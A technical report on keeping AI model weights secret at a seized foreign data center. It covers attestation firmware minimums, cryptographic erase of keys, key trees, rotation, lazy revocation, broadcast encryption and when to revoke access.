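With GPU passthrough, the driver runs inside the protected virtual machine, whose image the developer has approved. Revoking that driver's manifest would therefore block restarts at every site that uses the same image and GPU type until the developer supplied a new image. The host has to update the VBIOS, because it is stored on the GPU itself.

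### The developer's own minimum

A developer can set a minimum firmware version before the vendor declares older versions outdated. Intel's documentation separates the firmware's status from the decision to trust a server, and gives the example of a verifier that accepts outdated firmware because the missing fixes are minor. A developer can also be stricter than Intel's default by adding a minimum TDX module number to its broker's rule, which then applies from the next key request.

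For NVIDIA GPUs, the developer can check the driver and VBIOS versions that the verifier reports. These are text strings, so the rule has to split them into numbers before comparing them. Compared as text, driver 550.90 would appear newer than driver 550.127, because 9 comes after 1.

Rules that refuse servers based on named security advisories are less reliable. Intel found that its verification library could omit advisories about the TDX module from its results, although the status it returned was correct. A rule that checked only for a named advisory could therefore have accepted a vulnerable server. Intel released a fix in late 2025.

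Enforcing a new minimum immediately can shut out honest sites that have had no chance to update. If server makers are still as slow as the median maker in the SGX.Fail study, half of a maker's products would have no BIOS update 52 days after a flaw is disclosed. The developer could announce a deadline of, say, 90 days, which is still much shorter than Intel's default, and shorten it for flaws that attackers already use.

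The operator's work depends on the fix. For TCB-R 21, the operator can install the new TDX module while the server runs if the hypervisor supports the TDPRESERVING feature, and otherwise has to reset the server. Some earlier fixes needed a new BIOS and a full restart. Updates can also be hard to undo. For example, NVIDIA doesn't support returning from version 1.8.0 of its firmware for Hopper servers to 1.7.1 or earlier.

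Honest sites can also fail a firmware check for reasons unrelated to security. NVIDIA repaired some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changed the hardware measurements that verifiers check. With drivers from r550.0 to r550.90.12, the repair could make attestation fail, though NVIDIA says the failures were not a security vulnerability.

### A seizing host can install the update

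Suppose the example's servers have Intel processors and the operator never installed the February fix. Soldiers seize the site in December 2026. The developer leaves the site's account open, but the developer's verifier uses the early data. The 60 idle servers are OutOfDate and get no key, so the host has up to 440 working servers. The host then installs the new TDX module on those 60 servers. They become UpToDate, the broker sends them the data key, and the host has 500 working servers.

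The host can probably find an update easily. Van Schaik and colleagues scraped about 173,000 microcode updates from computer makers' websites. One copy of the right file would serve all 60 servers, because vendors make these updates for a type of machine, not a particular customer.

Intel's reference file applies to every server of the same type, not only those in the seized building. Suppose an honest site in a neighboring country has 200 servers of that type that also lack the fix. The developer's broker would refuse any that restarted. If they crashed as often as the serving programs that Saereesitthipitak and colleagues studied, and every crash forced a new key request, about 23 of the 200 would still be running after a week unless the operator updated them. The developer could apply its own minimum to the seized site alone, but if it can identify that site's requests, it can refuse them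 all.

The 40 servers with sealed keys can start with their old firmware. The host needs to update a running server only if that server restarts and has to request the key again.

### Where a minimum version helps

Raising the minimum version works best against a flaw that lets the host read protected memory. The host can use the flaw only while the same server has both vulnerable firmware and the data key. If the broker requires the fix, the host can't get the key without installing it, which removes the flaw. The host could try to update, collect the key and then return to the older BIOS, but that requires a reboot, which erases the key from memory.

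The developer has to enforce the minimum before a seizure, while it can still have servers restarted. It can set a deadline for the operator to install the firmware fix and restart any server that got its key on an older version. No copy would then be running on firmware with a flaw that was public at the last deadline.

After a seizure, raising the minimum no longer protects the running copies, because the host can choose not to patch the 400 servers that hold the data key. Each time Intel discloses a flaw, the host learns of another attack it could try on them. The minimum may still limit the number of attempts, though the host needs only one to succeed. Experimental attacks often crash the machine, and a server that restarts with old firmware won't get the key again.

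Some hosts can't meet a higher minimum. Intel has a category for flaws it doesn't plan to fix on a given processor, and it may not assess processors past their support period. If no fix exists, the minimum shuts those machines out permanently.

A higher minimum can also make revoking processors in Intel's registration service more useful. If the minimum depends on a number in the certificate, the certificates a host has already downloaded fail, and Intel won't issue new ones to a revoked processor. This might not work for TCB-R 21, because the TDX module's number is in the evidence rather than the certificate, so an old certificate may be enough. A host that had saved the certificates AMD issues in advance for future firmware might not need AMD's help after updating.

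Requiring a minimum firmware version can't exclude a host that attacks the hardware directly if the vendor offers no fix for the attack. Intel (2025) has not promised a fix for physical attacks like TEE.fail.

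## Destroying the keys to stored weights

A host that extracts a chip's signing key can forge evidence of any firmware version. It can use the forgery to get the data key only if a key service can still supply that key. If the developer has erased the site's wrapping key, the host can't get the data key even with perfect evidence. Erasing a key while leaving the encrypted data in place is called crypto-shredding or cryptographic erase.

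The example's one-terabyte checkpoint is encrypted with a 32-byte data key. Overwriting the file would require access to every disk that holds it. Destroying the key makes all copies of the encrypted file unreadable at once, including backups the developer can't reach or doesn't know about. Anyone who finds such a backup later would have to guess the key from 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

### Backup tapes in 1996

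Boneh and Lipton (1996) proposed destroying keys as a way to delete files from backup tapes in *A Revocable Backup System*. Copies of a deleted file usually remained on tapes in a cellar or off site, and an operator erasing them one by one could miss a tape. Their system encrypts each file with a random key before writing it to tape. The user can then make every copy unreadable by having the system destroy the key. Under ordinary encryption the owner keeps the key and a court can order them to reveal it, but they cannot reveal a key that the system has destroyed.

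In October 1996, Tim May objected in the mailing-list thread *"Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers* that keys are data too, so destroying them only moves the problem from erasing the stored data to erasing the keys. He expected many internet providers to keep backups of the disk that held the keys.

Boneh and Lipton had an answer for the backups their own system makes. It has to back up its key file, because a disk crash would otherwise make every tape useless. But an old backup of the key file still contains keys that the user has since deleted. The system therefore encrypts the key file under a new master key each time:

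1. The user deletes a file's key. Yesterday's backup of the key file still contains it, encrypted under yesterday's master key.
2. At the next backup, the system generates a new master key and erases yesterday's.
3. It encrypts the current key file under the new master key and writes it to tape. Nobody can now read yesterday's backup of the key file, so the deleted key is gone.

With daily backups, a deletion becomes permanent within 24 hours. One of the system's housekeeping tools shortens the key file by moving old entries to an unencrypted file on tape. By design, nobody can revoke the corresponding backups afterwards. A developer whose staff archive old key records could accidentally lose the ability to revoke backups in the same way.

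The master key must survive a crash, so Boneh and Lipton suggest splitting it among several servers. With five servers, any three of which can rebuild the key, the site can lose two servers and still recover it. Once three servers have erased their shares of an old key, it can't be rebuilt, even if the other two secretly kept theirs. Perlman, in *File System Design with Assured Delete*, also says it is difficult to keep keys safe for a set time and then reliably destroy every copy. Her design gives the job to an outside service that needs little trust, which she calls an ephemerizer.

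### NIST's conditions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers cryptographic erase in Revision 2 of Special Publication 800-88, which it published on September 26, 2025. The guideline is Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. The public draft that Chandramouli and Hibbard released in July sets out when an owner should consider the method. Three of its conditions matter most for model weights:

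- **The owner encrypted the data before storing it.** If an engineer once copied unencrypted weights to a disk at the site, perhaps for a speed test, destroying the key does nothing to that copy.
- **The encryption is strong.** Recovering the data takes only as much effort as breaking the weaker of the key and the cipher. The final version asks for at least 128 bits of security, according to BitRaser, a vendor of erasure software. A randomly generated 32-byte key for the standard cipher AES offers 256.
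- **The owner destroys every copy of the key.** The draft warns against relying on cryptographic erase if anyone has backed up the key or put it in escrow (deposited it with a third party), unless the owner is confident about how and where those copies were kept.

The third condition is the hardest for a developer to meet, because the developer's design depends on keeping keys outside the host's storage and sending them to servers. NIST's announcement of the final version of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* lists a clarification of when externally managed keys may be acceptable among the main changes.

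Under the draft, an owner may destroy a wrapping key instead of the data key if the wrapping is strong enough. The developer then has to destroy every key that has wrapped the data key. If the developer has switched to a new version of *K*, the host's disks may still hold a copy of the data key that the old version can unwrap. BitRaser's summary also lists derivation keys among those to destroy. If the developer computes *K* from a master secret, erasing *K* alone is not enough, because anyone with the secret can compute it again. If Azure exported *K* to the servers, the developer must also destroy the copies in their memory.

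The draft describes cryptographic erase as possibly the only workable option for cloud storage, because the owner can't physically access the disks. A developer whose weights are stored in a seized building is in the same position.

### Weights that must stay secret for decades

According to Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure company Blancco, the final guideline also cautions against relying on cryptographic erase for data that will stay sensitive for a long time, because future computers, including quantum computers, could make it insufficient. The ciphertext stays on the host's disks, so the host could keep it and decrypt the weights if such computers become available.

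The messages that delivered the data key may be easier to break than the cipher on the file. Experts consider AES with a 32-byte key safe against large quantum computers, according to SC Media's *How the NSA is getting ready for the coming quantum codebreaking revolution*. But the key service encrypts the data key to the server's temporary public key, and the host can record that message. If the service uses an older public-key method such as RSA, a host with a large quantum computer could one day decrypt the recording and obtain the data key, even though the developer destroyed *K* years earlier.

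NIST has standardized replacements for those methods. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2024) lists FIPS 203, 204 and 205 as the standards for algorithms that resist quantum computers, and FIPS 203 covers key agreement. A developer should use it for key delivery from the start, because switching later doesn't protect messages the host has already recorded. How much this matters depends on the model. Most checkpoints will have little commercial value in 20 years, but one that can help build weapons, or that has memorized private data, might still be worth decrypting.

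### What is lost at each level of the key tree

A developer with several sites can arrange its keys as a tree. A root key *R* encrypts each site's wrapping key, which encrypts the data keys for that site. Here *a* and *b* are two checkpoints:

```
R            root key
├── K1       wrapping key, example site
│   ├── D1a  data key, checkpoint a
│   └── D1b  data key, checkpoint b
└── K2       wrapping key, honest site
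    ├── D2a  data key, checkpoint a
    └── D2b  data key, checkpoint b
```

Destroying a key makes everything below it unreadable, as long as no copy of a lower key survives outside the tree.

| Key destroyed | What becomes unreadable | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| D1a, with all its wrapped copies | Checkpoint *a* as encrypted for the example site, including backups | Checkpoint *b* there; everything at the honest site |
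| K1 | Every checkpoint encrypted for the example site, wherever the files lie | Everything at the honest site |
| R | Every file at both sites | Files the developer keeps under a separate root |

Destroying a single data key is harder than it looks in the diagram, because the host may have the wrapped key on disk beside the file. If the developer erases its own record of D1a, K1 can still unwrap the host's copy. To destroy one checkpoint and spare another, the developer can give each checkpoint its own wrapping key, or keep the wrapped data keys in its own broker and never ship them.

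Storage makers are adding a similar arrangement to drives. Suhler describes a standard called Key Per I/O, which lets a drive use a different key for each person's files. A separate appliance stores the keys, and the drive loses its copies whenever the power goes off. Deleting one person's key from the appliance makes that person's data unreadable on every drive.

After the developer destroys K1, old backups of its key database still contain a copy encrypted under *R*. Boneh and Lipton's method can make these backups unreadable too. The developer generates a new root, encrypts K2 and any other surviving site keys under it, leaves out K1 and destroys *R*. For 20 surviving sites, this means re-encrypting only 640 bytes of keys.

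Destroying the root key *R* without replacing it cuts off every site at once. This might make sense if an intruder had copied the whole key database and was trying to obtain *R*. The developer must keep its own copy of the weights under a separate root key, or it would lose access to the model too.

### Why each site needs its own data key

If both sites shared one data key *D*, K2 would still unlock *D* at the honest site after the developer destroyed K1 in response to the seizure. A bribed administrator there, or an attack on one of the site's chips, could then expose *D* and allow the seized weights to be decrypted. To prevent this, the developer would also have to destroy K2, and the honest site couldn't restart a server until it received a newly encrypted file.

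The risk grows with the number of sites. If each of *n* sites has an independent probability *p* of leaking its data key, the probability that at least one leaks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten sites each have an independent 1% risk of leaking a key, the chance of at least one leak is about 9.6%. Any of those leaks would open the file in the seized building if the sites share a key, but if each site has its own, only a leak of the seized site's key would. A thief with another site's key would also need that site's file, and would have to get that terabyte of data out of a building the host doesn't control.

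Giving each site its own key takes little extra work. Encrypting the checkpoint again takes a little over eight minutes per site at 2 gigabytes a second. The sites can no longer copy the encrypted file from one another, so the developer has to send each site its own version. Using a separate key for every server in one building would add almost no protection, because a host that extracts any one of those keys can decrypt the weights.

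The developer should also use a separate key for each checkpoint, because it may want to destroy the checkpoints separately and because one key should encrypt only a limited amount of data. The 2025 version of IEEE 1619, the standard for the cipher in most self-encrypting drives, recommends encrypting at most 1 tebibyte with one key and forbids more than 256 tebibytes, according to *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues, 2026). The example's checkpoint is about 0.91 tebibytes, so encrypting a second one with the same key would exceed the recommended limit for that cipher.

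### Waiting periods

Cloud key services delay deleting a key so that customers can reverse a mistake. As of 2025, AWS let customers choose a wait of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. Google Cloud's default was also 30 days, and customers could generally choose a wait of 1 to 120 days. Azure kept a deleted key recoverable for 7 to 90 days, with 90 as the default. An authorized Azure administrator could end the wait early unless the customer had turned on purge protection.

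The key doesn't work during the waiting period before deletion, but an administrator with the right permission can cancel the deletion and restore the key. If the developer orders deletion on AWS two days after the seizure, the key is deleted 9 days after the seizure at the earliest and 32 days after it by default. Until then, the host can still try to force or trick someone into canceling the deletion. The developer can make this harder by withdrawing the permission to cancel from everyone who doesn't need it.

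Disabling the key comes before deleting it because disabling usually takes effect within minutes and the developer can undo it. The time between the two steps also lets the developer find out what else depends on the key. An honest site that used K1 by mistake would keep serving the model until a server restarted, perhaps weeks later. The developer should therefore check its logs for every account that has used the key before ordering deletion, instead of waiting for complaints.

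Some arrangements avoid the waiting period for deleting a key. According to AWS, a customer who imported its own key material can delete it, which makes the key unusable almost at once. But whoever has the original material can import it again, so the developer must destroy the original too. If an AWS key has several pieces of imported material, deleting any one of them makes the key unusable but might leave the piece that encrypted the data key. Customers who connect AWS to their own key manager can delete the key there, and a developer that runs its own key service has a waiting period only if it chooses one.

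### What destruction adds and what it costs

Withdrawing the key-release policy already stops the 60 idle servers, and destroying *K* stops no others. But *K* still exists after a withdrawal, and the host government could try to get it. It could arrest the developer's local staff and demand the key for their release, obtain a court order against a subsidiary, send forged instructions to an administrator, or break into the administrator's account. None of these can work once the developer has destroyed every copy of *K*.

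This protection is limited because the developer still has the weights at home, and a government with hostages can demand those instead. It would have to receive a terabyte rather than the key's 32 bytes, so one frightened employee is much less likely to hand them over quietly. The host may also keep up the pressure because it doesn't believe that *K* is gone.

Nobody can undo the destruction of the keys, so the stored file is useless even if the seizure turns out to be a false alarm or the host returns the building. The developer can replace the weights themselves by encrypting its own copy under a new key and sending it again, which takes about 13 minutes per terabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Until the new copy arrives, any server that needs the broker stays down.

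Losing data that exists only at the site is more serious. A customer may have trained its own version of the model there, or stored records under the same wrapping key, and destroying the key would destroy those too. Perlman's design allows separate keys for different classes of data, and a developer could similarly give customers' data its own wrapping key. But a customized model contains most of what the original does, so the developer would probably want to destroy its key too.

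### The example after destruction

The table compares a developer who stops after the withdrawal with one who blocks the example site, disables *K*, confirms the seizure and then destroys every copy of *K*.

| Part of the example | After withdrawal only | After destruction of *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 60 idle servers | No data key while the developer holds out | No data key from the developer, ever |
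| Backup at the second site | Unreadable while *K* stays secret | Unreadable without a surviving copy of *D* |
| 400 running servers | Keep working; the developer could let them restart | Keep working; the developer can no longer help them restart |
| 40 servers with sealed keys | Start normally | Start normally |

The host has up to 440 working servers in either case. The developer has not erased the weights under NIST's third condition, because each of the 40 idle servers has a sealed copy of *D* and each of the 400 running ones may have a copy in memory. Destroying *K* does not affect these copies, and the host needs to extract only one of them to read the file and the backup.

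If no server had held a sealed key and a power cut had stopped all 400 running servers, no working copy of *D* would have remained in the building. Destroying *K* would then have made the weights there permanently unreadable, unless the host had already extracted *D* or could decrypt a recorded key delivery.

### Why the developer can't check that the host kept no key

Suppose the host gives the building back after a month and declares that it kept nothing. The developer cannot verify this by asking the host to decrypt a message. Success would show that the host has the key, but a host that has it can pretend to fail. A copy of *D* would also be easy to keep, since it is 64 characters long in hexadecimal and fits on a slip of paper.

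Attestation can't prove that every copy of the key *D* has been destroyed. It can show that a server is running the approved program, and that program can report that it has wiped its own copy. But the report covers only that program's memory at that moment. A technician could have taken the key from another server a week earlier, and the stolen copy would still work.

The storage industry has the same difficulty even when the owner is honest. Suhler asks in his slides how anyone could prove that all copies of a key are gone. In January 2026, Chandramouli and colleagues still listed what constitutes "proof" of sanitization as an open question. A newer feature for solid-state drives lets the owner read the storage after an erase to confirm that the original data is gone. The owner must have the drive to do this, and the check covers only that drive.

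NIST's July draft recommends a certificate for each piece of storage sanitized, recording the serial number, method, tool and person responsible. The certificate is useful when a contract ends normally and the operator wants to keep its reputation. It could still be wrong, because the device may report success too readily. The draft includes a sample product statement in which a drive that finds a defect where a key was stored tries to overwrite the spot, carries on and reports success if nothing else fails. A host that seized the building could also sign a false certificate.

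The developer can check its own side more thoroughly by listing every place it has ever stored *K*, destroying each copy in front of witnesses, and having an outside auditor compare the list with the key service's logs. Even a perfect audit would cover only the developer's copies of *K*, not the host's copies of *D*.

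## New keys for future checkpoints

The developer can't prove that the host has no copy of *D*, so it should assume that the host will keep the old checkpoint permanently. The developer can still withhold the next checkpoint and its key, because neither has reached the building. Engineers would call this change of key "rotation", but they also use that word for two other operations, neither of which removes access from a host that has the old file and its data key.

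### Three operations called rotation

In the table, *W* is the old checkpoint and *W*′ is the next one. *K*′ is a new wrapping key, and *D*′ is a new data key.

| Operation | What the developer produces | What a host with the old file and *D* can read |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the wrapping key | Enc(*K*′, *D*) | The old checkpoint |
| Re-encrypt the old weights | Enc(*D*′, *W*) | The old checkpoint, from the file it kept |
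| Encrypt the next checkpoint under a fresh data key | Enc(*D*′, *W*′) | The old checkpoint, but not the next one |

Replacing the wrapping key is quick because it changes only a few dozen bytes. *Key Rotation for Authenticated Encryption*, by Everspaugh, Paterson and colleagues, points out that the data key stays the same and questions whether this rotates keys at all. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* states that rotation doesn't change existing data keys, re-encrypt any data or help if a data key has leaked.

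Rotating a wrapping key on AWS doesn't retire the old key material. By default, AWS keeps all earlier material until the customer deletes the whole key, and it automatically uses the right version to decrypt. Existing encrypted disks and snapshots likewise stay under the material that first encrypted them. If the developer responded to the seizure only by rotating *K* on AWS, the 60 idle servers could still get *D*. To retire *K*, the developer has to create a separate key, wrap *D* under it for the honest sites and disable *K*.

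Re-encrypting the old weights with a new key helps against a thief who has the old data key but not the file. Once every site has replaced its file and deleted the old one, the stolen key can't decrypt any file at those sites. Re-encryption doesn't help against a host that has seized the building, because the host already has the old file and won't delete it on request.

Some encryption schemes let a storage company convert a file from one key to another without seeing its contents. The owner computes a short token from the old and new keys, and the company applies it to the file. Everspaugh and colleagues built a version, ReCrypt, in which someone who knows the old key learns nothing useful from the converted file. Their prototype converts about 116 kilobytes a second, so a single process would take about 100 days to convert a terabyte. The developer has its own copy of the weights and can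 encrypt it with a new key in minutes. Either way, the company holding the file still has to delete the old version.

If a host has both the old file and *D*, the developer can only deny it the next checkpoint, by encrypting that checkpoint with a new data key. The developer generates this key, *D*′, at random, encrypts the new weights with it, and wraps *D*′ only for sites it still trusts.

### Lazy revocation

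Designers of shared file systems accepted the same limit two decades ago. When a user loses access to encrypted files, the owner can re-encrypt every file immediately, or wait and encrypt each one under a new key the next time someone changes it. In *Lazy Revocation in Cryptographic File Systems*, Backes, Cachin and Oprea call the first option active revocation and the second lazy revocation, which they trace to an earlier system called Cepheus.

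Kallahalla, Riedel and colleagues (2003) used lazy revocation in Plutus, a file system for servers that users don't trust. They argue that it loses little security, because a removed reader could have copied the old files while they still had access. It also avoids a lot of re-encryption. Seven months of logs from MIT contained 29,203 removals of users from access lists, and active revocation would have required re-encrypting files after each one.

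The floppy-disk argument applies only if the host has extracted the weights or *D*. If the host has only the encrypted file, the developer can still prevent it from decrypting the weights by refusing it the old key. A developer using lazy revocation can therefore skip re-encrypting old weights, but should still stop the key broker from releasing the old key to the host.

Plutus also shows how to relate old keys to new ones safely. The owner computes each new file key *F* from the last one with an RSA private key (*d*, *N*), and readers can go back with the matching key (*e*, *N*):

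*F*ᵥ₊₁ = *F*ᵥᵈ mod *N* and *F*ᵥ₋₁ = *F*ᵥᵉ mod *N*

With toy values *N* = 33, *d* = 7 and *e* = 3, a first key of 4 gives a next key of 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. A reader who has 16 can compute 16³ mod 33 = 4 and use it to open older files. With real key sizes, a removed reader who has only the old key can't compute the new one without the owner's private key.

Backes and colleagues define a formal test for this. An attacker gets every key so far and must tell the next key from a random string. The scheme is secure if the attacker does hardly better than guessing. Hashing each data key to produce the next would fail this test, because a host with *D* could compute the keys to every later checkpoint.

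The developer shouldn't copy the backward step either. Anyone who stole the newest key at an honest site could use that step to work out *D* and open the old file in the seized building. Plutus used the step so that readers wouldn't have to store many keys. But a developer with 50 checkpoints has only 1,600 bytes of data keys to store, so it can use independent random keys, which are simpler and safer.

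### Broadcast encryption

Plutus assumes that the remaining readers can ask the owner for the new key, which a device that never goes online can't do. Broadcast encryption works for such devices. The sender publishes one encrypted file that every permitted device can open with keys installed at the factory, and the excluded devices can't open it even if their owners pool their keys.

*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2002) describes a framework in which the sender encrypts the content under a fresh key. The sender then divides the permitted devices into groups and encrypts the fresh key once for each group, under a key that only the group's members can derive. These encrypted keys go in a header at the front of the file.

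The authors' subset-difference scheme keeps the number of groups small. It treats the devices as the leaves of a binary tree, and each group consists of all devices under one node except those under a lower node. Suppose there are eight devices and the sender wants to exclude devices 1 and 3. Three groups cover the rest:

- all eight devices except 1 to 4, which leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8
- devices 1 and 2 except 1, which leaves 2
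- devices 3 and 4 except 3, which leaves 4

Excluding *r* devices takes at most 2*r* − 1 encrypted keys, so excluding two takes at most three. Excluding devices 1 and 5 would take only two, because each half of the tree then forms one group that leaves out a single device. In the paper's simulations, which excluded randomly chosen devices, the average was about 1.25*r*. The number of encrypted keys doesn't grow with the number of devices that remain, but each of *N* devices has to store about ½(log₂ *N*)² keys.

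If the sender excludes 500 of 1,048,576 devices, the header needs at most 999 encrypted keys, which take up about 32 kilobytes. Each device stores about 200 keys. Encrypting the fresh key separately for each of the remaining 1,048,076 devices would make the header about 34 megabytes. That is large for a small update, but about 0.003% of a one-terabyte checkpoint.

A developer therefore needs broadcast encryption only if it sends updates to very many devices that must open them offline, and probably only if the updates are small. With a few dozen data centers, it can wrap *D*′ under each trusted site's own key and send the seized site nothing. Like an allowlist of chips, this is also safer than an exclusion list if the developer's records are incomplete.

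The 40 servers with sealed keys can't open a new checkpoint until the developer sends them its key. If the developer had given them broadcast keys instead, they could open each new checkpoint offline until the developer published one that excluded them.

### New discs and old discs

The best-known use of the subset-difference scheme is AACS, the copy protection on HD-DVD and Blu-ray discs, as Bhattacherjee and Sarkar note in *An Analysis of the Naor-Naor-Lotspiech Subset Difference Algorithm*. A player uses its device keys to recover a disc's title key, which decrypts the film. *AACS*, a series of blog posts from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes what happened when people extracted device keys from players. The authority in charge of AACS could have studios change the headers of new discs so that the extracted keys didn't work on those discs, but the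 keys still opened every disc the studios had already sold.

The first leaked player keys appeared online in February 2007, and the first discs that excluded them were due in shops in late May. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (Princeton CITP, 2007) attributes part of the delay to a license term that gave player makers 90 days' notice. Customers who got the discs a few days early found that the leaked keys failed. But SlySoft, a company that sold copying software, had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret. It added that key to its program before the new discs officially went on sale. Freedom to Tinker reported that after four generations of disc keys, popular copying programs could still decrypt discs from every generation.

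A state with a seized data center could likewise keep a second source in reserve, such as a bribed administrator at a site it has not seized. The new key protects the next checkpoint only as long as every site that receives the key keeps it secret. The developer can respond faster than the film studios could, because it can change the next checkpoint's key the same day without pressing new discs.

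Excluding an attacker can also backfire. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) explains that an attacker who fears exclusion keeps the stolen keys secret, but has no reason to do so once excluded. Similarly, a host that has secretly extracted *D* while still receiving new checkpoints would want to hide the theft, but might publish the old weights if the developer cuts it off. This risk hardly matters after an open seizure, since the host already expects to be cut off. Cutting off a friendly-looking site is a harder choice when the developer only suspects it of theft.

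### Patches between checkpoints

A new key can fail to protect a new checkpoint if the developer sends the checkpoint as a set of changes to the old one. Some training systems already send weights this way to save bandwidth. In reinforcement learning, many machines generate answers with the current model while others update its weights, so the new weights must constantly be sent to the machines generating answers.

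*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes PULSE, a system that compares two consecutive checkpoints and sends only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. Many updates are too small to alter the 16-bit numbers the model runs on, so most positions stay the same. The receiver overwrites the changed weights and gets an exact copy of the new checkpoint. After compression, the patch is about 79 times smaller than the full file. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a reduction of about 100 times.

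The host may have the old weights, so a patch needs careful protection even though it is useless to anyone without them. At PULSE's ratio, the example's one-terabyte checkpoint would need a patch of about 13 gigabytes, which an accomplice at an honest site could carry out on a memory stick. Patches between real releases would be larger, because those releases are months of training apart and would differ in many more places.

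The developer has to encrypt every patch after the cutoff under a key the host never gets, because missing one patch wouldn't stop the host for long. PULSE's patches contain new values rather than differences, so a host that missed one but got the next would still have most of the current weights. If the developer sent honest sites a full checkpoint instead, a thief who relied on the delivered file would also have to move the whole terabyte.

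Patches can also keep old keys in use. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) notes that several systems retain a previous checkpoint to find or apply the changes. If an honest site rebuilds the current model from an old encrypted file whenever a server restarts, it needs that file's data key each time. The developer then can't destroy the old key at that site until it has sent a complete new checkpoint.

### Adapters, compressed versions and old wrapping keys

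An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, for example to make it better at programming. The developer might train a new adapter for the old checkpoint and encrypt the adapter under *D*, since both files belong to the same model. If the host has *D* and obtains the encrypted adapter, it gains an improvement that the developer made after the seizure.

Compressed versions cause similar problems. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the example's checkpoint to about 250 gigabytes. If a script compresses the next checkpoint but reuses the old data key, the host can read nearly everything in *W*′ without *D*′. Compressed copies of the old checkpoint may also have separate data keys, which the developer could overlook when it destroys *D*. It is safest to have the build system generate a new key for every file it produces, and to record which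 checkpoint each file came from.

The new key also needs safe delivery. These two wrapped keys look harmless, but a host with *D* or the seized site's wrapping key *K*₁ can open one of them:

Enc(*D*, *D*′) and Enc(*K*₁, *D*′)

The version wrapped under *D* is tempting because every server running the old checkpoint has had *D*, so the developer could send the new key to all of them in one message. The version wrapped under *K*₁ could result from an automatic release process that still lists the seized site. Rotating *K*₁ on AWS wouldn't prevent this, because AWS treats a rotated key as the same key, and an account that had permission to use it before the rotation would normally still have it.

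Before releasing the next checkpoint, the developer can check for such mistakes by assuming that the host has every key that ever entered the building and every encrypted file the developer has sent anywhere. If the host could then obtain *D*′ through any sequence of decryptions, the developer needs to replace *D*′ and encrypt the checkpoint again.

### How quickly an old checkpoint loses value

Withholding new checkpoints hurts the host only as the old checkpoint falls behind newer models. One way to estimate how fast that happens is to measure how long it takes before anyone can download an equally good model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI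 had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

Other measurements give a wider range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and puts the best open model of mid-2026 at 3.4 months behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions aren't available to train on. The private figures may well be more accurate for a host that wants to use the model on its own problems.

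Even for a single model, the estimated lag depends on the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches DeepSeek V3, an open model from December 2024, to Claude 3 Opus and gets a lag of 9.8 months. SemiAnalysis matches DeepSeek V3 to GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the lag would be about seven months.

If the example's checkpoint was the best released model when the soldiers arrived in December 2026, the host would stay ahead of anyone using a downloadable model until about April 2027 by Epoch AI's average, or until August to October by the private benchmarks. If the checkpoint was already three months old, the host would have one month left by Epoch AI's average. An unreleased model could stay ahead longer, because these estimates cover only models the public can use.

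Most of the running copies would outlast that advantage. At the fault rate used earlier for 32,000 GPUs, about 304 of the 400 servers would still be running after four months. For a host that wants a commercial or military edge, the developer's next releases matter more than hardware faults.

This depends on the host not getting the new checkpoints some other way. Princeton CITP modeled the same contest for discs. If a disc's value decays exponentially with time constant *L*, and attackers break a new player every *C* days on average, the studios keep roughly this share of the value that copy protection could give them:

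*C* / (*C* + *L*)

As a rough analogy, suppose *L* is four months for a checkpoint. A developer that loses one checkpoint a year to a leak keeps 12/16, or 75%, of the value of protecting its checkpoints. If it loses one a month, it keeps 20%. New keys therefore preserve little of this value for a developer whose remaining sites leak often.

### Dangerous capabilities do not expire

A host that wants to cause harm may not need the best model available. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report of October 29, 2026 on GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. The model produced working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases when given security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. An old checkpoint with that ability still has it after a better model appears, and software makers will keep publishing fixes for it to work from.

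The seized copy seems to add little danger where open models, which anyone can download, already have the same abilities. But the lag figures are averages over many tasks, and open models could trail by much longer in a particular field, such as designing pathogens, especially if their developers deliberately removed that knowledge. Protection against a new pathogen could also take far longer than fixing a browser, which defenders can do within weeks.

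New keys can't remove an ability from checkpoints the developer has already delivered. If the main worry is misuse rather than lost advantage, the developer has to act before the first delivery. It could send an exposed site only checkpoints whose dangerous abilities are already matched by open models, or a version trained without those abilities. The site's customers would get a weaker model from the start, which they may not accept if a rival developer offers its best one.

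## Authority, order of action and side effects

When soldiers seize a data center abroad, the developer may at first know only that it can't reach anyone there. A missile strike or a cut cable would look the same, so the developer has to decide whether to revoke access before it knows what happened.

Let *p* be the probability of a seizure, *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *L* the loss that the action would prevent in a real seizure. Acting is better than not acting when

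*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing the key broker does 1 unit of harm in a false alarm and prevents 49 units in a real seizure. The developer should then close it if a seizure is more than 2% likely. Destroying the keys might do 40 units of harm in a false alarm, because customers lose data. It might prevent only 10 more units in a real seizure, because the closed broker already denies keys to the idle servers. The developer should then destroy the keys only if a seizure is more than 80% likely. The threshold for destroying keys will usually be much higher than the one for closing the broker, because the developer can reopen a broker but can't recreate a destroyed key.

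### Who can order each action

| Action | Who can order it | Whose help it needs | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close key release | Developer | The cloud provider, if it runs the key service; the host, if the broker is on site | Yes, usually within minutes |
| Deny the site's chips | Developer | Every other broker that can release the data key | Yes |
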